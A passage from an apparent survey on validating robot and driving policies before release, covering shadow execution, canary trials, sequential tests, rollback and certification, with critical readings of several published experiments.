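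Ross and Bagnell analysed how such errors build up in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in situations that an expert creates. In the worst case, one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where the policy gets every later step wrong. In a 100-step task, it would then make 0.1 mistakes on average in a shadow run, but about 5 if it acted. While mistakes are rare, this worst-case average grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

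Many policies recover from their mistakes, so this is an upper limit, not a forecast. But an ordinary shadow run provides little evidence about whether the candidate would recover.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Driving researchers have compared open-loop scores with closed-loop performance for years. They mostly use recordings instead of live shadow runs, but the usual score in both cases is how closely the policy's output matches what the human driver did.

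Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. How well the open-loop score tracked driving quality depended heavily on the choice of validation data and error measure. An open-loop score can therefore provide some information, but a low average error isn't enough to show that a model drives well.

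Five years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a starker mismatch in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They used nuPlan, a large set of real driving data with a simulator. Their best open-loop results came from a planner that received no information about its surroundings except the centre line of its route. It could forecast a human's path well because people mostly follow their lane, but it couldn't brake for other vehicles because it received no data about them. In closed loop, planners built on simple rules did better than the learned ones.

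*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) also uses recorded drives but scores the policy by simulating its plan. The policy plans from one recorded moment, and a simple simulation moves the car along that plan for four seconds while the other traffic follows its recorded path. The score includes collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress along the route, so a safe plan can score well even if it differs from the human's. This score agrees better with closed-loop results than distance from the human path does, but the policy gets no new images during the four seconds and the other drivers don't react to the car.

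*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a policy can recover. Before the test, Gaussian splatting produces images of the scene from other positions, headings and speeds. The score gives more weight to the images closest to where the policy's plan would have taken the car. In the lane-keeping example, one image might show the road from 40 cm to the right, so a policy that didn't steer back would score badly.

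Its scores explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulation results (*R*² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. The comparison was with a simulator, so any fault in the simulated traffic could affect both sides of the comparison.

### A setting that shadow data could choose

Open-loop data can sometimes be enough for purposes less demanding than predicting success. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, used it to choose the stiffness of a robot arm's controller. Their policies output target positions, and the controller pulls the gripper towards each target like a spring with that stiffness.

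They applied each policy to images from recorded human demonstrations and fed the proposed movements into a learned model of the arm's motion. They then compared the predicted effort and energy with limits taken from the demonstrations. If the policy's effort is *U*_effort times its limit and its energy *U*_energy times its limit, the movements should shrink by a factor of

*s* = min(1, 1/*U*_effort, 1/√*U*_energy).

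The stiffness is then multiplied by *s*². For example, if the effort is 1.2 times its limit and the energy is twice its limit, *s* is about 0.71 and the stiffness is halved.

To check the method, they also calculated the setting from movements that the policies made in a simulator, in closed loop. The table gives the results for three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Stiffness factor, shadow | Stiffness factor, closed loop | Success, shadow setting | Success, closed-loop setting |
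|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.699 | 0.646 | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Object | 0.461 | 0.460 | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Spatial | 0.531 | 0.546 | 88.3% | 88.1% |

Yang and colleagues say the factors are within 0.05 of each other, though they differ by 0.053 on the Goal tasks. Overall success was 87.9% with the shadow settings, 88.0% with the closed-loop settings, and 78.5% at the controller's default stiffness.

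The result is encouraging but narrow. A single factor summarises many movements, so it can be right even if the predictions for individual movements are poor. Yang and colleagues also limit *s* to a fixed range, which could make the two methods agree more closely wherever the limit applies. The images came from successful human demonstrations, not live work. On a real arm, the shadow settings raised the success rate of one type of policy from 50% to 73% over 40 trials, but there was no closed-loop setting to compare them with. These results do not show that a shadow run could have predicted the 73% success rate.

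### Faults that live inputs reveal

A shadow run can find the many faults that depend only on the current input, not on what the candidate did before, with almost no physical risk. For example, a dirty lens, a frozen camera or an odd label may crash the software or produce an impossible command. Simulation can miss these faults because a simulator usually contains only the sensor faults that someone thought to add. Critics of open-loop testing are right, however, that it can't establish how well a candidate will drive or pick.

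The rule of three works fairly well for faults such as software crashes. In 30 days, one arm that picks every five seconds gives the candidate about 518,000 live images. If none of them crashes the software, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about six per million, provided the images are independent and later work is similar. These images provide much less evidence about dropped packages, because the candidate hasn't lifted any.

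Delays are also easier to measure in shadow execution than in a simulator, which may pause until the policy returns an action. If the arm needs each action within 200 milliseconds, the team can count how many arrive late, including at the busiest time of day.

Shadow runs can also look for unfamiliar inputs without a second policy for comparison. *An Overview* describes a detector that learns only from normal driving data and flags anything unlike it, and its method can be simple and light enough to run in the car. Another option is to test one component at a time. In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024), such a test found images that a lane-marking detector handled badly, though these were adversarial images made from a dataset rather than images encountered on the road.

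### Short simulated continuations

A team can recover some of the consequences that shadow execution leaves unobserved by simulating the candidate's behavior for a few seconds. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) develops VAAFO using this approach. A virtual car makes its own decisions and may diverge from the real car. Each virtual car runs for a limited time, and new ones start at set intervals.

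In the lane-keeping example, suppose that each virtual car starts in the centre of the lane, where the real car is. These are the offsets it would reach:

| Offset corrected per step | After 2 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 cm | 100 cm |
| 2% | 33 cm | 64 cm |
| 10% | 18 cm | 20 cm |

After two seconds, the three policies no longer look alike, although none has reached the line. A longer continuation separates them further but is less realistic. The sensors measure where objects are relative to the real car, so Wang has to convert those positions to be relative to the virtual car. If a parked van hides a cyclist from the real car, the conversion can't reveal the cyclist, even when the virtual car would have a clear view. Other drivers react only to the real car. If the virtual car brakes and the real one doesn't, the car behind may drive straight through the virtual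 car.

Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) ran several virtual cars at once, each from a different starting state, in field experiments with pedestrians crossing the road. This covered a wider range of situations and exposed unsafe ones that nobody had specified in advance, especially where the system was prone to detecting objects that weren't there. In the lane-keeping example, starting a virtual car 60 cm off centre would test the policy's correction without waiting for a driver to drift that far.

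The warehouse team could similarly copy the current pile into a digital twin and let the candidate make its next three picks there. That might reveal a package sliding off the pile, but not a problem that takes 50 picks to develop.

A learner can observe the real consequences of its actions only by executing them. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, the learner takes control whenever it expects its own action to outperform the existing controller's. This lets it observe those consequences, but a learner that overestimates how well its actions will perform will take control when it shouldn't.

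### Privacy, computing and the human standard

A shadow run carries little physical risk but raises privacy concerns. Cameras on cars record passengers, pedestrians and people's homes, and the most useful clips are often of accidents or near misses. In April 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) mentions training on the vehicle itself through *federated learning*, in which cars send changes to the model instead of their recordings. Engineers then can't watch the recordings to find out why the shadow model and the driver disagreed.

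Running two policies takes about twice the computing power of running one. A policy the size of OpenVLA, with about 7 billion parameters, needs around 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, and a second policy of that size needs another 14 GB. The team can run the candidate on a separate computer to protect the working version, but the measured delays are realistic only if that computer matches the one used after release.

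Human drivers are a biased standard. If most of them pass a school slightly above the speed limit, a policy that obeys the limit will disagree with them, and developers who treat each disagreement as an error will train the policy to speed. In the warehouse, the working version can be biased too. If it avoids plastic bags whenever it can, a candidate that handles them well will make different choices in the log, and the team will need live picks to find out that the candidate was right.

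## Limited live trials and rollback

In a canary trial, the candidate does a small share of the real work. This is the first time it lifts a package, even if it has already spent a month in shadow mode. The team has to decide beforehand how much harm it will accept to learn whether the candidate is fit for release.

### Designing the trial

The team can hand over whole arms or sites, one kind of task, or certain hours to the new skill. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes web canary tests in which the unit is the user's device, and a streaming company has many of these. A warehouse has few arms, and picks by the same arm tend to be similar because they share a camera, gripper and conveyor belt.

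If each arm makes *m* picks, and two picks by the same arm have correlation *ρ*, then *n* picks carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.01, 5,000 picks by five arms are worth about 455 independent picks. Running the same five arms ten times as long only raises this to 495, whereas 5,000 picks spread over fifty arms are worth about 2,500. Switching each arm between the two versions at randomly chosen hours compares every arm with itself, as long as the team ignores the first picks after each switch.

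Limits on speed, force and working area reduce the harm a failure can do, but they also change what the trial tests. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. On the same path, its acceleration also falls to a quarter, so the package pulls much less on the suction cups. A grip that holds at half speed may fail at full speed, so the team also needs a full-speed trial. A controller that the candidate can't override should enforce the limits.

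A human supervisor may react too late to prevent a first accident, but can more reliably stop the trial before a second. If the supervisor takes one second to notice a problem and press the stop button, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time. The team also has to decide in advance how to count interventions, because leaving them out of the results can make a bad candidate look good when a nervous supervisor steps in often.

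Anyone near the arm should be able to stop the trial without giving a reason, but restarting it should need the approval of someone who didn't train the candidate. Software can stop a trial too. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes canary tests at Netflix that end automatically when performance gets worse, so developers don't have to watch them.

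The working version should run at the same time as the candidate, so that a day of wet packages affects both. The comparison can require many trials if the versions perform similarly. A conventional test needs about 1,450 independent picks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 2.5-point improvement in Amazon's trial of learned pick ranking.

### A budget for harm

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, turn the acceptable harm into a rule for how much work each stage may expose. The team sets a budget and a small probability *δ* of exceeding it. The cost of the trial is how much worse the exposed units do than they would have done under the old version, which the team has to estimate. If stage *t* may exceed the budget with probability Δₜ, the whole release meets the limit as long as

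1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) ≤ *δ*.

With five equal stages and *δ* = 5%, each stage gets a risk of about 1%.

Suppose the working version almost never damages packages, and the team will accept 20 damaged ones. The team thinks the candidate might damage as many as 2% of the packages it picks. The first stage can then include about 590 picks, because at that rate the chance of more than 20 damaged packages is about 1%. If three packages are damaged, the team can accept 17 more, and the 95% upper bound on the damage rate is 1.3%, so the next stage can include about 730 picks. If none are damaged, it can include about 2,300. Li and colleagues apply the same principle using a full probability distribution instead of one cautious rate.

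Their method was designed for business metrics, where gains can offset losses. A robot team shouldn't treat a thousand fewer dropped packages as making up for an injured hand, so it needs a separate rule for injuries, such as stopping the trial after the first one. The method also assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's result, which is often false for successive picks from a pile.

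### 500 runs or 5,000

If a defect makes the candidate fail once in 1,000 runs on average, and runs are independent, a 500-run trial has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of producing no failures. For a 5,000-run trial, the chance is under 1%.

| Runs | Chance that the defect stays hidden | Expected failures if the trial runs to the end | Expected failures if it stops at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
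| 500 | 61% | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 2 | 0.86 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.99 |

The longer trial would cause an expected 4.5 more failures than the short one, or 0.6 more if each trial stops at its first failure. These have to be weighed against the failures expected after release. A fleet making 5 million picks a day would have about 5,000 failures a day from this defect. The short trial has a 61% chance of missing the defect, so about 3,000 failures would be expected on the first day of full release, compared with about 34 after the longer trial.

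The longer trial is clearly better if the failure is a dropped package. But if the failure could crush someone's hand, the team shouldn't rely on a live trial to find the defect, because even one such injury is too many. The team has to make the injury impossible or very unlikely first, for instance with a force limit or a fence.

The length of a live trial also depends on how long each task takes. At five seconds a pick, one arm makes 5,000 picks in about seven hours. A robot whose task takes ten minutes would need about 35 days without a break to complete the same number of trials.

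Stopping at the first failure also rejects good candidates. If the team would accept one failure in 10,000 runs, a candidate with exactly that failure rate has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 5,000 runs. Stopping at the third failure instead lowers its risk of rejection to about 1.4%, but raises the defective candidate's chance of passing from 0.7% to 12%.

### Why checking early causes errors

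A team running a seven-hour trial will want to look at the results before the end. If the two versions are equally good, a conventional test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when the team looks once. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%. A team that acts on the first significant result will sometimes release a candidate that isn't better or roll back one that isn't worse.

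Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, made this argument about web experiments, whose dashboards encourage constant checking of results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

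One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as a gambler's money. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison*, run the two versions in pairs and start with *X* = 1. After each pair they update

*X* ← *X*(1 + *ξ*(*r*_new − *r*_old)),

where *r* is a score between 0 and 1, and *ξ* is the size of the bet, also between 0 and 1 and chosen before the result is known. With *ξ* = 0.5, *X* grows by half when only the candidate succeeds, halves when only the old version succeeds, and otherwise stays the same.

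If the candidate is no better, the bets don't make money on average, and a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The team can therefore check *X* after every pair and declare the candidate better as soon as *X* reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. Eight pairs in which only the candidate succeeds are enough, or ten such pairs and one with the opposite result. A second series of bets, that the candidate is worse, can trigger a rollback.

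The 5% is the chance that a candidate passes if it is no better than the old version. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues instead state their theorem as the chance that a candidate is no better if it has passed, which doesn't follow. Suppose only ten of 100 candidates are improvements, and the test detects eight of them. It may also pass 5% of the other 90, so more than a third of the candidates that pass would be no better than the old version.

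A *confidence sequence* does the same for an estimate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of confidence intervals that is valid over unlimited time. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size fixed in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate, so the team can stop the trial at any time.

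The price is a wider interval. For *n* runs without a failure, the ordinary upper bound *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. One simple confidence sequence, which gives equal weight to all possible failure rates, uses

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05/(*n* + 1).

After 300 clean runs, the bound is 2.9% instead of 1%, and reaching 1% takes about 980 clean runs instead of 299. Other confidence sequences are tighter when failures are rare, but the team has to choose one before seeing the results.

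### How many trials early stopping saves

A test that remains valid forever is wasteful if the team knows it will never run more than 500 trials, for example. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called STEP for this case. The team first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. A program then checks every possible pair of success counts for the two policies and marks as many as it can as stopping points without exceeding that error rate over the whole evaluation.

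Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to results from real robots, with an error limit of 5%, and from simulation, with a limit of 1%:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Clean a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects (real) | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
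| Put a carrot on a plate, two policies (real) | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

The three simulated tasks took 392 trials per policy in total, 29% fewer than the 554 needed by one earlier sequential method and 32% fewer than the 578 needed by another. A fixed test that used all the data took 1,500. Each figure comes from one sequence of results, so a repeated comparison could take more or fewer trials to reach a decision.

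The undecided cases matter most for a team improving a skill that already works. Snyder and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference as small as those in the carrot tests would require a limit of about 500 trials per policy, roughly ten times what robotics papers normally run. Early stopping saves few trials when the versions are nearly equal.

Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed. The 2026 method scores how far each attempt got instead of only whether it succeeded. On five real tasks with a nominal total of 500 trials, STEP needed 376 using success alone, and the newer method needed 286 using partial scores. In the simulated tests, STEP needed 1,280 of 2,000 trials and the newer method needed 598. But partial scores and success rates measure different things, so a candidate that usually gets further through the task may still finish it less often, or crush the package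 at the last step.

Comparing five candidate policies means testing ten pairs, and dividing a 5% error limit equally leaves 0.5% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a larger share to pairs that simulation predicts will be easy to separate. Once the test has decided a pair, that pair's share passes to the remaining ones. A bad simulator can slow the test, but it can't raise the error rate above the limit if the team fixes the shares before the first real trial. The method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than existing methods with similar guarantees. For a team that doubts its simulator, using simulated results to set the shares is safer than treating them as evidence of success.

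All these tests assume that trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations. A candidate can also beat the old version before it has completed enough runs to show that it is safe. Suppose it wins after 20 trials with no dangerous failures. By the calculation behind the rule of three, such failures could still occur on up to 14% of runs. Stopping there saves trials but could miss rare failures. The team should stop early if the sequential test shows that the candidate is worse, but keep testing a winning candidate until it has completed enough runs to meet the safety requirement.

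### Widening the release

After a successful trial, the team gives the candidate more of the work in steps. Li and colleagues point out that technology companies normally choose the users for each step at random from all their customers. The users in each step are then a small, fair sample of those in the full release.

Robot teams have good reasons to choose their first site differently, since they may want one near their engineers, with experienced staff, tidy belts and steady lighting. But if low sunlight through a loading door interferes with the candidate's camera, even a large number of picks in a windowless building won't reveal the problem. In the spill-cleaning test above, the policy succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones. A team that began with the familiar objects would have expected almost three times the success rate it later got with the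 unfamiliar ones.

An easy site is a sensible place to look for major faults because a supervisor can respond quickly there, but the team shouldn't assume the same success rate at other sites. Before widening the release, the team could test the candidate skill on one arm at each of 20 randomly chosen sites, which covers far more conditions than 20 arms at one site. Supervising 20 sites is harder, so the speed and force limits may have to stay in place longer.

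The size of each expansion also matters. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a system has worked without failure so far, an assessor who began with no idea of its failure rate should give it only a one in eleven chance of completing ten times as much further work without failure. A tenfold expansion after a clean trial therefore needs evidence from earlier stages or an allowance for the failures that may follow. Some problems appear only at scale. If every arm starts sending packages out faster, the vehicles that carry them away may jam, even though a trial on 5% of the arms caused no trouble.

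Limited trials can make results worse. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested canary trials for prediction models that retrain as their data change. A new model first handled 20% of the cases and then all of them, with the old model ready to return. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary and its rollback improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams, because the old model had kept making mistakes while the trial delayed a better one.

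That result doesn't transfer directly to robots, where one failure can do far more harm than a wrong prediction, but robots face the same problem of speed. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that a model can't adapt in time if conditions change again before its trial ends. A robot fleet that produces several policies in an afternoon can't give each one a seven-hour trial. It has to test fewer versions or rely on limits that hold for all of them.

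### Rollback on a physical system

Most of the harm from a faulty program happens before anyone decides to restore the old one, and the restoration itself takes a fraction of a second. Suppose 100 arms each make a pick every five seconds, the candidate program begins to fail 20% of the time, and the alarm sounds after ten minutes. By then, the arms have failed 2,400 picks.

The robot then has to reach a safe state before the old version takes over, and which state is safe depends on what the robot is doing. An arm holding a package over an empty belt can lower it and let go. If a person is underneath, the arm should hold on, so its suction pump has to stay on. If the arm has pinned someone's hand, it has to back away instead of freezing in place. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a flying one has to land. The team has to work out these cases before the trial and have a simple controller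 handle them, since the candidate may be what has failed.

After a rollback, the old version may face a situation it has never encountered. For example, if the candidate has left a steep wall of boxes at the back of the belt, the pile may be unlike those on which the old version was evaluated. Someone may have to clear the belt first. The old version must also be able to read any settings, maps or calibration files that the candidate changed.

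Restoring the old version won't help if the new one didn't cause the failure. A dirty lens, for example, will mislead both versions. Sadeghian and colleagues address this by recording the cause of each rollback. If the cause was corrupted inputs, their system blocks retraining until the inputs have been clean for 200 consecutive cases or a time limit expires. If the cause was a poor new model, it allows retraining sooner when the old model is also doing badly. A robot team could make the same distinction, but should also keep the arm in its safe state while the inputs are bad.

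Some effects of a failure remain after rollback. A package sent to the wrong city can be returned at a cost, but rollback can't undo an injury. The candidate's picks also stay in the logs and can influence the next round of training unless the team labels them. Rollback limits the number of further failures, but only the limits on speed, force and exposure reduce the harm from failures that happen before it.

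### A certificate that ignores skill versions

Restoring or replacing a skill also complicates certification. An inspector who certifies a robot needs a way to tell later whether it is still the same robot. One way is to identify the robot by a *hash* of its files, a short code that changes whenever the files change. If those files include the grasping skill, every canary trial changes the hash and may require a new certificate.

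*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving skill versions out of the hash. The hash covers skill names, such as "grasp" and "place", along with the robot's operating rules and some other settings. Adding a skill called "throw" therefore changes the hash, but a new version of "grasp" does not.

Researchers ran 100 canary cycles on a simulated Franka arm, a seven-joint research robot. The identity stayed the same through all 400 recorded steps. When they included the versions in the hash, every cycle produced three different identities. They crashed the monitoring software in 50 trials, and the system withdrew the new version each time. Without the code that handles these crashes, the new version stayed active in all 50.

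An obvious objection is that the result is true by definition, since a hash that excludes versions can't change when only a version changes. Qin and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the other design, run on the same work, does lose the property. Their answer shows that the choice of what to include in the hash has consequences, but not that excluding versions is the right choice.

The more serious objection is that the certificate then provides little assurance about behaviour. Qin and colleagues accept that a later grasping skill could use much more aggressive torque, a change they call "invisible to identity yet real to physics". They answer that other parts of the system must supply this assurance. One checks whether a new version is acceptable, and another checks each use of a skill against a contract.

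This answer is reasonable if the contract limits what can hurt someone. Suppose an inspector has certified a separate controller that caps the arm's force and speed, whatever the skill's commands. Replacing the skill leaves that protection intact, as with a verified monitor around an unverified policy. But the certificate then covers only the limits. It doesn't assure anyone that the new version grasps packages well or avoids harm that the limits don't prevent. The paper's claim that a robot certified once can take on "arbitrary capability evolution" is therefore too strong if the certificate was meant to cover performance.

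The experiment also tested the record-keeping, not the canary trial's ability to catch bad skills. Each cycle lasted 30 seconds and included five grasps. A skill that fails one time in ten would get through five grasps without a failure 59% of the time. The system promotes a candidate even if it received no tasks during the trial, whereas Sadeghian and colleagues roll back a model if too few results arrive in time. A robot system should not promote a skill without evidence from the trial.

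A team could keep two codes, one for the certified limits and one for the exact versions in use, and record both with every action. The certificate could then remain valid after a routine update, and an investigator could still tell, for example, which version of a grasping skill tore a package.

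## Experiments that run the stages in sequence

Most of the studies so far test one stage at a time, so they can't show how much risk a whole series of stages removes. *Governed Capability Evolution*, by Qin and colleagues, appears to contain the most direct test of a series. The researchers put new versions of three robot skills through seven stages, from registration to rollback. The staged process did much better on safety than replacing each skill immediately, but the experiment ran entirely in simulation, with faults the researchers had planted.

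### Four checks and seven stages

Four checks compare the candidate with the version in use and with the software around it:

| Check | What it asks | A fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the robot's planner still call the skill? | The skill expects its inputs in a new format |
| Policy (here, the system's operating rules) | Do the rules cover everything the skill can do? | The skill asks for direct control of the motors |
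| Behaviour | Do its test runs resemble those of the old version? | More retries, or rougher movements |
| Recovery | Can the system still notice a failure, stop safely and go back? | The skill no longer supports a safe stop |

The behaviour check uses six averages from recorded runs: success, duration, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. Qin and colleagues explain the need for it with the example of a grasping skill whose new version squeezes 40% harder and skips an alignment step. The new version succeeds more often and stays below the force limit, so a guard that checks one action at a time allows it. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18% of runs, and the rollback procedure depended on the skipped step.

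The process first registers the candidate, which the robot can't yet use, and then applies the checks. The candidate next runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated simulation with added noise, delays and missing tools, and then in shadow execution. Activation depends on the results so far and on the setting, so a candidate may be acceptable in simulation but not beside people. There is no separate canary trial, but a monitor tracks the active version, and the last stage restores the old one if necessary.

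### Safer, but hardly better than standing still

The testbed was a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of these skills, Qin and colleagues made six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. They compared the staged process with immediate replacement and with never upgrading, over six rounds and 15 random seeds. These are the averages in the last round:

| | No upgrades | Immediate replacement | Staged process |
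|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The difference in unsafe activations is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003). The rate had been 100% in the fourth round, however, so it did not rise steadily to 60%. Immediate replacement activates every candidate, so the rate probably reflects how many of that round's candidates were faulty.

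In Qin and colleagues' experiment, immediate replacement gained 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading, while the staged process gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These results don't support their conclusion that staging keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. With a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, even the 1.9-point gain could be chance, and never upgrading was just as safe.

One reason may be that the process rejected many good upgrades. The four checks alone rejected none of 18 good candidates and stopped 18 of 24 faulty ones. In a later experiment, the process stopped every faulty candidate under three sets of rules, intended for simulation, real robots and spaces shared with people. The same results list a "false accept rate" of 54%, 59% and 64%. Qin and colleagues define this rate as the share of faulty candidates activated, so it should be zero if the process stopped them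 all. The percentages match 49, 53 and 58 out of 90 good candidates, and the accompanying text says that stricter rules reject more candidates, including good ones. The percentages are therefore most likely the share of good upgrades rejected, which was more than half under each set of rules.

### The bound behind a zero

By the rule of three, zero unsafe activations is stronger evidence of safety when there are more activations in total, but Qin and colleagues don't report the total. With one candidate per round, there were at most 90 activations across six rounds and 15 seeds, and fewer if the process refused any candidates.

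| Assumption | Activations | 95% upper bound on the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate became active | 90 | 3.3% |
| Only the good candidates did, and they made up 6/14 of those offered | about 39 | 7.4% |
| The process also refused 54% of the good ones | about 18 | 15% |

Even the first bound would be too weak for a fleet that updates its skills several times a day. At an unsafe rate of 3.3%, such a fleet would activate an unsafe version about once every 30 updates.

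The bounds also assume that the activations are independent, but the same few upgrades recurred. Each of the three skills received the same six kinds of good upgrade and the same eight kinds of fault, with identical scores on the checks. Counting kinds of fault may be more informative. If the process stopped all eight, the upper bound on the share of kinds it would miss is 31%, assuming the eight are a random sample of the faults in real upgrades.

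### What each stage contributed

To find out which stages mattered, Qin and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of the process | Faulty candidates stopped | Faulty candidates activated | Unsafe activations | Task success | Rollbacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 67.7% | 79.6% |
| No recovery check | 70.8% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 67.5% | 58.3% |
| No shadow execution | 66.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 67.2% | 74.1% |
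| No rollback | 75.0% | 0% | 8.3% | 66.2% | 4.2% |
| No monitoring | 62.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 66.8% | 52.1% |
| No sandbox | 58.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| Interface and policy checks only | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 65.8% | 41.7% |
| Immediate replacement | 0% | 100% | 40.0% | 72.9% | – |

Removing the sandbox gave worse results than removing monitoring on every measure except rollback, although Qin and colleagues call the loss of monitoring the most severe. This supports putting simulation early, since it exposes nobody to harm and prevented more unsafe activations than any other stage. Task success differed by at most 1.9 points between versions of the process, well within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about five points.

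These figures should be read with caution because only the first and last rows come from complete experiments. For the others, the researchers took the logs of the complete process, ignored one stage's decisions and recalculated the outcome. They report that re-running two versions, those without shadow execution and without monitoring, gave results within two points, but elsewhere in the paper they list re-running the same two as future work. Also, in every row but the last, the shares of faulty candidates stopped and activated add up to 75%, leaving a quarter unaccounted for. These may be the six that passed the four checks and that, according to the paper, later stages caught.

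A separate experiment compared the sandbox with shadow execution. Of the regressions that either stage detected, the sandbox found 60% and shadow execution found the other 40%, including every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only with live input timing. This is good evidence that the two stages caught different faults. The experiment doesn't show how many faults both missed, so the stages may still share a blind spot.

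The "live" input in this experiment was also simulated. Shadow execution on a real robot adds real packages, lighting and sensor faults, but here it added a second simulation with different timing. A sandbox with more realistic timing might have found the same regressions.

The last test added sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar object positions to make active versions drift. Rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of 240 attempts (79.8% in the abstract, 79.6% in the detailed results). A failure rate of one in five is high for a last defence, especially in a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a real arm may first have to free itself from whatever it is touching.

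### Faults made to fit the checks

The researchers designed each fault to violate one of their four checks. Every good upgrade scored at least 0.997 for overall compatibility, and every faulty one scored at most 0.963. Raising the thresholds by 10% therefore stopped all the faulty upgrades without rejecting any good ones. Retraining a neural network would rarely produce such a clear gap, because the same update can make a robot better at handling boxes and worse at handling bags.

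The division into four checks also has less support than the paper claims. Of the eight kinds of fault tested, the interface, policy and behaviour checks each caught two. The other two passed all four checks, so the recovery check never stopped a candidate in that test.

It is also unclear how much physics the main results involved. Qin and colleagues describe a testbed built on PyBullet, a physics simulator, in which assessing one candidate took 2 to 5 seconds. But they also report that a run of the main experiment with all three strategies took 89 milliseconds in a lighter simulated environment. If the success rates come from that environment, they are little evidence of how the skills would cope with slipping packages or colliding arms.

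The researchers were also evaluating their own system, and they compared it mainly with a team that tests nothing. A fairer comparison would be with a team that runs each candidate in a simulator, requires it to beat the old version, and keeps the old version ready as a fallback. Other researchers could make that comparison, since the code and logs are public.

### From a simulated gate to a real arm

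Two later systems use real robots, which this experiment did not, but they run fewer stages. Both have language models write and revise robot skills as code in simulation, accept only revisions that pass a gate, then freeze the resulting code and run it on physical arms. Neither includes shadow execution or a canary trial.

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. One model writes programs using only camera images and other information that a real robot would have. A second diagnoses failures using the simulator's hidden data, such as exact object positions. The third, the Governor, uses 25 new simulated rollouts to decide whether a proposed skill enters the library, checking whether tasks succeed and whether anything that worked before now fails. Even if all 25 rollouts succeeded, a failure rate of up to 11% would still be plausible.

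The Governor also compares the written skill with what the program did. In one recorded case, the writing model proposed four lessons from a successful run in which a robot put a bowl in a tray. The Governor accepted a rule for identifying the left-hand bowl but rejected one for checking that the bowl moves with the gripper, because the program had never run that check.

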